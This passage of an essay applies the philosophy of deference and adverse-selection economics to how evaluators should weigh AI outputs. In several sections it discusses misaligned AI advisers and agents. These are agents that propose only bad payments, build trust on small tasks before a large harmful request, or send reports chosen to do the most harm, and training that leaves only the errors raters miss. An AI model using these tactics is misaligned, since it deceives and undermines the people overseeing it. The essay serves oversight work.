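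Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, has advice for that situation. Imagine that your weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't copy the 5%, and you shouldn't ignore it either. You should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. With H for the claim, P′ for the adviser's probabilities and X for what only you know,

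P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X).

Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a "guru" and reserves "expert" for one whose opinion you would adopt unchanged.

Suppose a system that checks a company's payments gives a 0.9 probability that an invoice is a duplicate. A clerk knows that the warehouse received two deliveries, but the system has no access to the warehouse's records. There are two deliveries in 90% of cases where a second invoice is genuine and in 5% of cases where it is a duplicate. Multiplying the original 9 to 1 odds of a duplicate by 0.05/0.9 reduces them to 1 to 2, a probability of about 0.33, so the clerk should probably pay. If the system had already seen the delivery records, its 0.9 would take them into account, and adjusting it would count the same fact twice.

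The calculation assumes that nothing the system has seen changes how strongly two deliveries count as evidence, and the clerk may struggle to judge whether that is true. Elga's listener has to guess how a human forecaster would react to the news, but the clerk can often give the system the missing fact and run it again. It is better to supply the fact without the conclusion, because a model told that an invoice is genuine may simply agree.

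### Replacing one's own reasons

Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely right. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone crazy. Linda Zagzebski, who adapted the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority in 2012 and 2013, argues for stronger deference. On her pre-emption thesis, an authority's belief replaces the listener's own reasons for and against a claim. Her opponents hold that even the best source's testimony is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

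The main argument for pre-emption, also from Raz, concerns track records. The first premise, which is hard to dispute, is that if you always adopt the authority's view, you will be right exactly as often as the authority. The second is that if you sometimes keep your own view, you will be right less often. The conclusion is that you do best by deferring every time.

Suppose an authority gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, you get 700 right, and your errors are unrelated to the authority's. You will disagree on 340 questions, and the authority will be right on 270 of them. If you overrule it on half of these 340, chosen at random, you correct 35 of its mistakes and add 135 of your own, which reduces the number of correct answers from 900 to 800.

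But people don't overrule authorities at random. Jennifer Lackey has suggested deferring unless one is certain the authority is wrong, and Arnon Keren has suggested suspending judgement in some disagreements. Say the authority's answer strikes you as absurd on 20 questions, and you are right on 15 of them. Overruling it on only those 20 raises the score to 910, so the second premise is false.

A defender of pre-emption can answer that if you do better on those 20 questions, the other party was never your authority on them. This rescues the premise by narrowing the meaning of "authority", but the evaluator still has to work out whether the system is usually wrong when its output seems absurd. In the earlier example, the system was 95% accurate, and 95 of the 125 outputs that looked wrong to the evaluator were right.

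The second premise is weaker for probabilities than for yes-or-no answers. Alice's listener improves on her forecasts by moving to 70% instead of 75%, without being able to name any day on which she is wrong. Even so, Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes a practical case for full deference. An ideal reasoner could give their own view a little weight, but real people tend to give it too much and might do better with a policy of giving it none.

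### Four thousand pills

The standard objection to pre-emption, which Lackey argues forcefully, is the case of a doctor whose advice has always been excellent but who now tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's word replaces all the patient's reasons, the patient seems to have none left for recognising the advice as outrageous. An evaluator faces the same problem when an AI's output looks wrong, though the absurdity is usually less obvious.

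Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defended pre-emption in 2018, reply that the patient may not use their own reasons to settle how many pills to take, but may still use them for other purposes, such as judging whether the doctor should count as an authority. Constantin and Grundmann also question whether accepting the advice would be irrational at all. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, uses their argument to defend the narrower thesis that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

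Another reply is that the rule "If you regard someone as an authority on a claim, defer" has two readings. It could mean that once you have granted someone that status, you can't withdraw it and must defer. It could also mean only that you mustn't grant the status and then ignore the person's view. On the second reading, the patient can comply by no longer regarding the doctor as an authority. The danger is that an evaluator could do the same to an AI system whenever its answer is unwelcome, which wouldn't be deference.

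There must be some limit on when a patient can demote a doctor. Zagzebski's own answer is that the patient's belief about the pills is more likely to be true than the judgement that the doctor is a reliable guide. Suppose the patient is 99% sure that the doctor is reliable and 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient is more sure about the pills, so they keep that belief and demote the doctor.

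This comparison leaves out how likely an unreliable doctor would be to give this advice. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the claim's prior probability h is one in a million and initial trust r is 0.99. If one in a thousand of an unreliable doctor's prescriptions were this absurd, trust would drop to about 0.09. If only one in ten thousand were, trust would drop to about 0.50, and the patient should be unsure whether to trust medicine. The patient still shouldn't swallow the pills, because a mistake would be fatal, so the threshold for accepting the advice is close to 1.

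The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The patient has to use their knowledge about pills at some point, which conflicts with a strict reading of pre-emption, but they should use it only once. If an evaluator trusts a system less because its claim looks implausible, and then marks the claim down again for the same reason, they are counting the same doubt twice.

Evaluators who are unsure whether a system is the better judge might take a weighted average of its probability and their own. If the system gives a claim a probability of 0.9, the evaluator gives it 0.1, and the evaluator is 95% sure that the system is the better judge, the average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86. This works as a rough form of discounting when the disagreement is unsurprising. When the output looks badly wrong, the evaluator should lower the 95% before using it as a weight.

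Worsnip adds two cases in which an evaluator should be slower to object. The first is when experts broadly agree. It is hard to imagine most genuine experts in a field agreeing on something absurd, and if they did, the layperson might well be the one who was wrong. The second is when the evaluator isn't competent to judge the evidence, as when untrained people try to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet. Below some level of skill, adding one's own reading of the evidence probably makes the answer worse.

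### Choosing whom to trust

If the evaluator should respond to the pills by reconsidering who counts as an authority, they need a way to tell who does. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified third parties think of them, the experts' own interests and biases, and their track records.

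An expert's arguments are much less useful to a novice when the expert is a language model. Novices can't check the specialist steps, so Goldman looked at how experts argue, for instance whether one keeps answering the other's objections. Models can answer objections fluently whether or not they are right, although having two systems argue against each other may make their arguments somewhat more informative.

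The value of agreement as evidence depends on how independent the sources are. Goldman pointed out that someone who would repeat another person's view, whatever it is, adds no evidence. Worsnip reports Lackey's response that human experts do at least some checking of each other's work. Ten runs of one model are much closer to Goldman's case of repetition than to ten colleagues, and different models may share errors because their developers trained them on much of the same text.

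Third parties such as benchmark firms and outside auditors can still assess an AI, but their scores are narrower evidence than a human credential. A doctor who passes an exam has usually also spent years with patients, so the pass is partly a sign of that experience, but a model can do well on the same exam without it.

The model's interests are harder to assess because it has no salary or career to examine. The evaluator can instead ask what the developer stands to gain and what the training rewarded.

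Of the usual ways to judge a human expert, checking a track record works best for AI. Worsnip describes a circularity in doing this with human experts, since checking whether someone has been right about a subject seems to require knowing the subject already. Goldman replied that some claims become easy to check later. A novice can't calculate the date of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the predicted day. Evaluators can also test an AI on thousands of old cases with known outcomes, more than any human expert would agree to answer, but they have to make sure the answers weren't in its training data.

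### AI systems as authorities

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems can be authorities in Zagzebski's sense because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users, and calls them Artificial Epistemic Authorities. But Lange rejects pre-emption for them, because the familiar objections to it, such as uncritical deference and the entrenchment of errors, become more serious when the authority is opaque and its standing reinforces itself. Lange instead argues that users should treat an output as a contributory reason, which they weigh along with everything else they know.

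This fits the pills case, where the patient would have been helpless without a view of their own. It is less convincing for users who can't assess the evidence at all, because Worsnip's point about incompetence applies to them whether the expert is a person or a program. They can still contribute a record of how often the source has been right, as Alice's listener did.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions, and opposes the idea that people are obliged to rely on them. Even if the paper is right about expertise, that doesn't settle whether to defer. Total Trust requires only that the expert's probabilities stand in the right relation to the listener's, and Dorst and colleagues count objective chances and a person's own evidence as experts. Understanding might matter more in unfamiliar cases, where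 a human expert would notice that the usual methods no longer apply and an accurate predictor might keep using them.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, offers a way to use the theory of testimony without deciding what AI systems are. Bell treats "testifier" as a scientific model of an AI system, much as a physicist might treat a gas as a collection of billiard balls. Human terms such as "sincere" are then part of the model, and the evaluator has to ask where the AI differs from a human testifier.

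### Errors nobody can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency describes the most extreme case for deference. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict in advance. Such an agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you shouldn't be able to tell beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high. Similarly, short-term share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

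That is the epistemic half of the definition. The instrumental half concerns plans: the agent always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best plan you can think of. An ordinary person watching a chess program is roughly in this position. If the program makes a move that looks like a blunder, the right conclusion is that the move is very good or that the one you expected was bad. Looking wrong has stopped being evidence of a mistake. (Because the standard is the agent's own preferences, an efficient agent with the wrong aims would be no comfort.)

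Whether a system is efficient relative to you depends on your own abilities. Arbital counts chess programs as efficient relative to an ordinary player but not relative to all of humanity, and AlphaGo wasn't efficient relative to strong players in game 4, when they could see that its late moves lost points. A critical commenter under the entry objects that people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, whereas efficiency requires being at least as good in every way that bears on the task. That seems right for the models of 2026, which may be efficient relative to a given evaluator on some narrow tasks and plainly aren't on others. The Alignment Research Center has studied a related property in programs that estimate mathematical quantities. Its *Research update* proposes that such an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, which tests it against its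 own abilities, whereas Yudkowsky's test is against yours.

Efficiency is a stronger condition than Total Trust. Alice isn't efficient relative to her listener, who knows that her 75% forecasts are five points too high. If she were, the listener could do no better than adopt her forecast, as Reflection requires.

To find out whether a system is efficient relative to them, evaluators can record, before anyone knows the answers, whether they think each of its figures is too high or too low, and by how much. If their corrected figures turn out more accurate on new cases, the system isn't efficient relative to those evaluators. If they don't over a long run of varied cases, it may be. The test needs many cases. Even if evaluators object to 100 outputs and every output proves right, the true share of their objections that are correct could still be about 3%, which is too high to ignore where the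 acceptance threshold is 0.99.

An evaluator who is wrong in most disagreements with the system can still have something to add. If the system that is right 95% of the time said it was "95% sure" of every output, the evaluator could predict that its confidence would be 19 points too high on the outputs that look wrong, since only 76% of those are right.

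## Adverse selection and the dealer's spread

Doctors and used-car sellers usually know more than the people they deal with, but the seller gains if the buyer pays too much. When a counterparty gains from the evaluator's losses, its knowledge is a reason to be suspicious of its offers, because it can choose to make only those that favor it.

Adverse selection is the tendency of offers from a better-informed party to be worse for the recipient than they appear. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Siegelman, 2004) explains that insurers coined the phrase to describe how people use private knowledge of their own risk when deciding whether to buy cover. For example, life insurance at the average price is a bargain for a man who knows he will die tomorrow.

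Some AI systems are on the other side of a deal. A purchasing manager may receive an offer from a supplier's AI negotiator, and a shopping assistant may earn its developer a commission on whatever it recommends. An evaluator may suspect that training has given their own system aims that conflict with the evaluator's. Economists have worked out how much to discount offers from better-informed traders, though some of their assumptions don't hold for AI.

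### Cars that only the seller understands

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard model of adverse selection. After driving a car for a while, the owner knows whether it is good or a lemon, American slang for a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, and owners of good cars have little reason to sell.

Suppose that the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and that every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $10,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody should pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better cars will no longer sell, and the remaining cars are worth only about $5,600 on average to buyers. At every price, the average car for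 sale is worth three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

If the owners knew as little as the buyers, trade would go ahead. An average car would be worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer, and any price in between would suit both. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that dishonesty drives away. Evaluators lose out in a similar way if a few misaligned systems lead them to reject good work from other systems because they can't tell which are which.

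Akerlof lists remedies including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee helps because the seller bears the loss if a car breaks down. An AI system has no money to pay compensation, but its developer could offer it.

### What an available offer reveals

Selection can also make an offer worse than it looks even when nobody is trying to cheat. The winner of an auction is usually one of the people who most overestimated the item, a problem known as the winner's curse. Ricki Heicklen gives the example of a wheelbarrow that sells for $120 in shops. A bidder who thinks it is worth $200 bids $180 and beats a bidder who values it correctly and bids $108.

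An evaluator can run into the same problem when choosing among AI outputs. Suppose a manager asks a model for ten plans and scores each one, with a typical error of 10 points. If the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring plan will be overrated by about 15 points on average. The manager should expect the chosen plan to do worse than its score suggests, even if the model is honest.

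Heicklen's essay *Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection* (2024) finds similar effects in everyday life. An empty subway car on a crowded train may smell, and a parking space in New York may be open because local drivers know that parking there is about to become illegal. If one restaurant in a busy food court has no customers, its food is probably worse than its neighbours'. Some readers objected that most ordinary purchases, such as a carton of milk, turn out well. Heicklen replied that she was claiming only that trades are worse than they seem before you ask why they are available to you. Eating at the empty restaurant, for example, may still be better than going hungry. She changed the essay's original title because it had suggested that every trade is bad.

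Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, took this reasoning to its limit. In their worked example, two people consider a one-dollar bet on a claim. Call them Ruth, who wins if the claim is true, and Omar, who wins if it is false. The evidence takes one of five forms, with these probabilities:

| Evidence | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
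| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ruth can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Omar can't tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. Suppose the evidence is 3. Ruth knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the claim is two-thirds likely to be true. Omar knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the claim is two-thirds likely to be false. Both expect to win, so they bet if they reason no further.

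But suppose Ruth thinks about when Omar would accept. If the evidence were 1, he would know it and refuse, since the claim would then be 80% likely to be true. So if Ruth saw "1 or 2" and Omar accepted, the evidence would have to be 2, which is bad for her. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". Similarly, Omar should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5", because Ruth would never bet on 5, so her acceptance would mean the evidence was 4.

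In the actual case, Ruth sees "3 or 4". Omar would refuse if the evidence were 4, so his acceptance means that it is 3, and her chance of winning is only one-half. Omar can work out the same about his own chance. If they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet.

Milgrom and Stokey proved a general version, the no-trade theorem. It covers people who have already made every trade that benefits them all, who agree on how to interpret evidence, and who dislike risk or are neutral towards it. New private information can't then give them a trade that they all know they all want. (The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who refused to join any club that would have him as a member.)

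The theorem is compatible with accepting some of what an AI system offers. A programmer who needs a patch has a reason to deal with the system other than betting against it. But the car buyer, the bidder and Ruth would make the same mistake if they valued the offer without considering why it was open to them. An evaluator should ask what is likely to be true given that the counterparty made this offer and that it will take effect if the evaluator accepts. For a proposed payment, the evaluator should ask how often the payment would be sensible in the cases where this agent would propose it.

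### How a dealer sets two prices

Share dealers face this problem with every customer. A dealer posts an ask, the price at which anyone may buy from them, and a lower bid, the price at which anyone may sell to them. The gap between the two prices is the spread. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* that a dealer needs a spread even with no running costs and no profit, because some customers know more than the dealer does.

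In a simple version of their model, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. A share m of customers know its value, and they buy if it is 100 and sell if it is 0. The other customers trade for reasons of their own, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The dealer can't tell which customers are informed.

If the asset is worth 100, all the informed customers buy and so do half the others, so the next customer buys with probability

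m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2.

If the asset is worth 0, only uninformed customers buy, so the probability is (1 − m)/2. The two values were equally likely beforehand, and these two probabilities add up to 1. After a purchase, then, the asset is worth 100 with probability (1 + m)/2, and its expected value is 50(1 + m). This is the lowest ask at which the dealer doesn't lose money on average, and competition from other dealers prevents a higher one. The same reasoning about a sale gives the bid:

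ask = 50(1 + m), bid = 50(1 − m).

If a fifth of customers are informed (m = 0.2), the ask is 60 and the bid is 40. Over 1,000 separate days with one customer each, an average of 500 customers buy, 300 when the asset is worth 100 and 200 when it is worth 0, so what they buy is worth 60 on average. A dealer who charged 50 would lose an average of 10 per sale. At 60, the dealer breaks even, losing 4,000 to the 100 informed buyers (40 each) and making 4,000 from the 400 uninformed buyers (an average of 10 each).

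Before anyone arrives, the dealer values the asset at 50. If a customer buys, the dealer's estimate rises to 60, which is the price the customer paid, so the dealer has no reason to regret the sale. The ask is the dealer's estimate of the asset's value given that somebody wants to buy it, so it already includes what a purchase would reveal. The bid likewise includes what a customer's decision to sell would reveal.

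The spread, 100m, widens as the share of informed customers grows. It also depends on how much they know. If they are right only with probability q, the ask becomes

50[1 + m(2q − 1)].

If m stays at 0.2 but informed customers are right only three times out of four, the ask falls from 60 to 55. If they are right only half the time, their information is useless and the ask is 50. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the spread also widens when uninformed customers are more willing to refuse a bad price, because the dealer then has fewer customers to recover losses from. In one of their examples, the dealer can't break even at any ask once 30% of customers are informed, so selling stops.

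As long as trade continues, prices move towards the asset's true value. After one purchase, the dealer's estimate is 60, and the new bid and ask are 50 and about 69. Each further purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by (1 + m)/(1 − m), here 1.5, and each sale divides them by the same number. Uninformed purchases and sales tend to cancel out, while informed customers all trade in the same direction. If the asset is worth 100, the dealer needs about 60 customers on average to become 99% sure of it. With only a tenth of customers informed, the spread starts at half the width, but the dealer needs about 230 customers to become equally sure. The dealer loses money to informed customers but also learns from their trades what the asset is worth.

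### Larger trades get worse prices

Someone who knows that an asset is underpriced wants to buy a lot of it, while uninformed customers have no such preference for large trades. A large trade is therefore more likely to come from an informed trader, so dealers in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) give worse prices on large trades.

Suppose a fifth of the customers for the same asset are informed. For now, we assume they make only large trades. The uninformed customers split evenly between large purchases, small purchases, large sales and small sales. Of 1,000 customers, 300 make large purchases. The asset is worth 100 in 200 of those cases, so the dealer should ask about 67. Only uninformed customers make small purchases, so the ask for those stays at 50.

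An informed buyer can then make about 33 per unit on a large trade or 50 per unit on a small one. The large trade is more profitable if it is more than one and a half times the size of the small one. If it is smaller than that, some informed customers switch to small trades to get the better price. Both sizes then have a spread, which is still wider for large trades.

Dealers in this model are also unsure whether there is any news to trade on. A run of small trades makes them think there probably isn't, so they narrow the spread on large trades. That is reasonable here because Easley and O'Hara assume informed traders maximise their profit one trade at a time. A patient opponent could make small, harmless trades until the spread narrowed and then make a large one. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a clean record on minor tasks as proof that a major request is safe.

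### From a spread to a margin of evidence

An evaluator usually can't change the price of an AI's output, but can demand more evidence before accepting it. This extra evidence, beyond what they would otherwise require, is the counterpart of the dealer's spread.

Suppose an AI agent proposes payments, and the evaluator has estimated the probability that one of them is sound without considering why the agent proposed it. Let m be the probability that the agent is both opposed to the evaluator and fully informed, in which case it proposes every bad payment and no good ones. Otherwise it proposes half of all possible payments, whether they are good or bad. The proposal then multiplies the odds that the payment is sound by

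(1 − m)/(1 + m).

If m is 0.2, this ratio is two-thirds. To meet a threshold of 0.8, the payment needs odds of 4 to 1 after the adjustment, which requires odds of 6 to 1 before the adjustment, or a probability of about 0.86. The table shows the initial estimate needed at two thresholds.

| Probability that the agent is opposed and informed | Needed for a threshold of 0.80 | Needed for a threshold of 0.99 |
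|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.990 |
| 0.05 | 0.816 | 0.991 |
| 0.20 | 0.857 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 0.923 | 0.997 |

The margin is just as demanding at the higher threshold, though it looks tiny there. When m is 0.2, the evaluator can tolerate a 0.67% chance of error in the initial estimate instead of 1%.

These figures are too low for unusual requests. If a harmless agent would propose such a payment only one time in twenty, an m of 0.2 divides the odds by six, and the evaluator needs an initial estimate of 0.96 to meet the 0.8 threshold. So the evaluator must consider how often a system with nothing to gain would make such a request.

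The margin should be wider where the AI's advantage in knowledge is greatest. As with the dealer, if the agent recognises bad payments only with probability q, m(2q − 1) takes the place of m. A purchasing manager who knows office furniture as well as the agent does needs almost no margin for chairs, but may need a large one for cloud-computing contracts. (For these purposes, q should count only what the agent knows and the manager doesn't.)

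Large requests need a wider margin too, even when loss and gain grow in proportion and the acceptance threshold stays the same. An opposed agent has more to gain from a bad payment of $100,000 than from one of $1,000, and may save its bad proposals for the larger sums. In the example based on Easley and O'Hara, a large trade doubles the odds against the dealer, while a small one leaves them unchanged. If payments shifted the evaluator's odds in the same way, a threshold of 0.8 would require an initial estimate of 0.89 for a large payment and 0.8 for a small one.

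This adjustment is unnecessary if the initial estimate already takes selection into account. Suppose an evaluator has checked 200 past payments that this agent proposed, all of about this size, and found that 90% were sound. That figure already reflects the agent's choice of what to propose, so it needs no extra margin. The adjustment is for estimates from other sources, such as the evaluator's own reading of the invoice or a benchmark on which the agent had nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

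### Where the comparison with a dealer fails

An informed customer always gains at the dealer's expense, but an AI system may have no interest opposed to the evaluator's. If it shares the evaluator's aims, its knowledge makes the offer better than it looks, which economists call advantageous selection. If there is a 30% chance that the payment agent is informed and proposes only good payments, a 10% chance that it is informed and proposes only bad ones, and a 60% chance that it proposes half of the good ones and half of the bad ones, then a proposal multiplies the odds that the payment is sound by 1.5. An initial estimate of 0.73 is then enough to meet a threshold of 0.8. If the two informed cases were equally likely, the proposal wouldn't change the odds. The evaluator still has to ask what the offer reveals, but can't assume that it counts against the payment. The threshold has to rise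 if an opposed agent's payments would do more damage than honest mistakes. The winner's curse doesn't depend on motives, so an evaluator who picks the best-looking of several outputs should expect some disappointment even if the AI shares their aims.

The dealer recovers its losses from uninformed customers, but the evaluator has none. This affects the evaluator's risk but not the conditional estimate, because what an asset is worth given that somebody wants to buy it doesn't depend on who covers the dealer's losses. If m is 0.2, a dealer with 1,000 customers can expect about 200 informed ones, so the losses are fairly steady. An evaluator may deal with one model thousands of times, with an 80% chance that none of its offers are hostile and a 20% chance that the same hostile party is behind them all. The expected value of the next offer is the same as before, but in the hostile case the losses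 all come together. Glosten and Milgrom also assume the dealer has unlimited cash. An evaluator whom one transfer could ruin needs more protection than the formula provides, such as a limit on the loss from any single approval.

In the model, everyone eventually learns what the asset was worth, for example when a company announces its earnings, but evaluators often never find out whether an output was right. They can still use the margin, but they have to estimate m, whereas Glosten and Milgrom assume that the dealer knows how likely informed customers are. Evaluators' judgments are also less likely to converge on the truth. The dealer's prices do so because many informed people keep trading until the price is right, but an AI system's hundredth proposal may reveal nothing that its first didn't. An evaluator therefore shouldn't reduce the margin just because months have passed without visible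 trouble. Good results from fully checking a random sample of accepted outputs would be a better reason.

The last difference is that an informed trader decides on each trade, whereas training shapes an AI system's outputs in advance. A model that always recommends the most expensive software may have learned to do so in training, in which case today's recommendation is not evidence about today's prices. The evaluator should then set the margin for a whole class of tasks, based on what training probably rewarded in that class, and read less into the timing of any one offer.

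Training can also produce adverse selection without an adversary. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and human raters reject 60 of these and none of the good drafts. If training removes whatever the raters reject, the error rate falls from 10% to about 4%, but all 40 remaining errors are ones the raters miss. An evaluator with the same blind spots would find nothing wrong with any of the remaining drafts, so inspecting one would not help them judge whether it contains an error.

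### An experimental market for AI lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI* (CHI 2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested how people choose among AI systems of uncertain quality. They recruited 330 participants online. Each made 30 yes-or-no judgements, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each judgement themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for a correct answer and learned after each round whether the answer was right.

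Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and participants knew the number stayed the same but not what it was. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. That made six groups of 50 people. A seventh group of 30 faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty.

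We can calculate from these figures how often a sensible choice of system would be right. The researchers expected participants to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

| Lemons in the pool | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | not tested |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | not tested |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Participants handed over fewer decisions when there were more lemons, but they didn't adjust enough. Across two groups, one shown only names and the other accuracy scores, they handed over about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. With nine lemons, they should have handed over almost none. Their estimates of the number of lemons were too high when there were few and too low when there were many, and hardly improved over the 30 rounds. An evaluator who rarely learns whether an output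 was right would probably find it even harder to estimate m.

Accuracy scores had no clear effect on how often people used the AI systems, but they helped people choose better ones. Over each set of ten judgements, the scores raised earnings by about 36 coins with three lemons and 24 with six, or roughly one extra correct answer. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

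In the group that could identify the good system with certainty, participants still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 coins less than the roughly 810 they would have earned by letting the good system decide every time. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but the experiment didn't test them.

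The lemons were unrealistically bad, since they were right less often than a coin toss. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who recognised a lemon could have done well by reversing its answer, but the design didn't allow that. The simulated systems also didn't choose when to offer help, so the experiment is closer to Akerlof's used cars than to a dealer's informed customers.

Other laboratory studies have used games in which a better-informed player's choices do create selection. Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, found that participants took account of selection but responded more when it was adverse than when it was advantageous. If evaluators do the same, they will be better at discounting offers from an opponent than at giving extra credit to a well-informed ally. In *Experimenting with Dynamic Adverse Selection*, the severity of adverse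 selection changed over time, but about two-thirds of participants ignored time in their decisions. The results were similar when the researchers turned the game into an individual decision problem, so the difficulty can't lie only in predicting other players' choices.

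## How far to follow an adviser who may be misaligned

A patient should mostly defer to a good doctor, while a dealer facing an informed trader should widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. An evaluator with an AI system often can't tell which situation they are in.

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, worked out the best policy for this mixed case. Their adviser knows something about a question and reports a probability. With probability α, the alignment probability, the adviser reports truthfully. Otherwise it is misaligned and may report anything. The evaluator also has some evidence of their own, and needs a policy for what to do after each possible report. They score each policy by

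α × (average payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (average payoff if its reports do as much harm as possible).

The policy with the highest score gives the best guarantee, because a misaligned adviser can't push the evaluator's average payoff below that score. An evaluator who uses this rule allows for anything a misaligned AI might report but, as Dworczak and Smolin point out, doesn't have to believe that the AI is malicious.

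### The trust region

The paper's main theorem is that the best policy always amounts to choosing a set of probabilities called a trust region. If a report falls inside the region, the evaluator treats it as if it were true and combines it with their own evidence. If it falls outside, they replace it with the nearest safe belief, meaning the one in the region that would lead to the best decisions if the report were true. For a yes-or-no question, the region is a range, and the evaluator moves any report outside it to the nearest endpoint, which Dworczak and Smolin call clipping. If the range runs from 0.24 to 0.76, for example, a report of 0.99 becomes 0.76.

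A misaligned adviser can send any report, so the harm it can do depends on which responses it can trigger, not on which report triggers each one. If a report of 0.01 would make a doctor send a patient home whatever her own examination showed, a misaligned adviser can report 0.01 for the sickest patients. The doctor can prevent this only by never responding so sharply to any report. Once she has decided which responses to allow, clipping gives each report the allowed response that would be best if the report were honest, and this doesn't let a misaligned adviser do any more harm.

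The evaluator's own evidence keeps its full weight. They clip the report first and then combine the two by Bayes' rule.

### A doctor with an AI second opinion

In Dworczak and Smolin's example, a doctor decides whether to send a patient for further tests. Half of the patients are sick. An AI system reads the x-ray and reports a probability m that the patient is sick, and the doctor forms her own probability θ from an interview. Both probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors of one are unrelated to the errors of the other. The combined probability is

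mθ / [mθ + (1 − m)(1 − θ)].

Suppose first that a correct decision is worth the same for sick and healthy patients, so the doctor should order tests when the combined probability is above 0.5. If α is greater than one half, the lower edge of the trust region is

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α),

and the upper edge is 1 minus the lower one. The region runs from about 0.36 to 0.64 when α is 0.75, and from 0.24 to 0.76 when α is 0.9. If α is one half or less, it shrinks to the single point 0.5, and the doctor ignores the AI.

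Now suppose that the AI reports a probability of 0.99 that the patient is sick, while the doctor's own evidence gives 0.2. Taken at face value, the report gives odds of 99 to 1. The doctor's evidence divides those odds by four, which leaves a combined probability of about 0.96, so she orders tests. If α is 0.9, she should clip the report to 0.76, which gives odds of about 3.2 to 1. Dividing by four then leaves a probability of about 0.44, so she doesn't order tests. At this α, no report from the AI would lead her to test a patient if her own evidence gives 0.2.

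Counting cases shows why the edge of the region is at 0.76. In 1,000 cases with α at 0.9, the AI is truthful in 900, and about 215 of those reports are above 0.76. In the other 100 cases, the AI does the most harm by giving high reports for the 50 patients it thinks are probably healthy and low reports for the rest. About a quarter of those 50 are sick. The doctor therefore gets about 265 reports above 0.76, and about 76% of those patients are sick. The edge already allows for the chance that a report comes from a misaligned AI, just as a dealer's ask allows for who might be buying. A misaligned AI does less harm with a moderate report, so only truthful systems give moderate reports, and the doctor can believe them.

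The same assumptions tell us how often the doctor would decide correctly under three policies, if a misaligned AI does its worst.

| α | Trust region | Ignoring the AI | Taking every report at face value | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 75% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 75% | 68.8% | 76.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 75% | 77.5% | 79.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 75% | 82.8% | 82.8% |

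If the AI has a 0.75 probability of being aligned, a doctor who believes every report is less accurate on average than one with no AI. At 0.9, clipping lowers her accuracy with a truthful AI from 83.3% to 82.4%, but raises it with a misaligned one from 25% to about 55%. That is still well below the 75% she would achieve alone.

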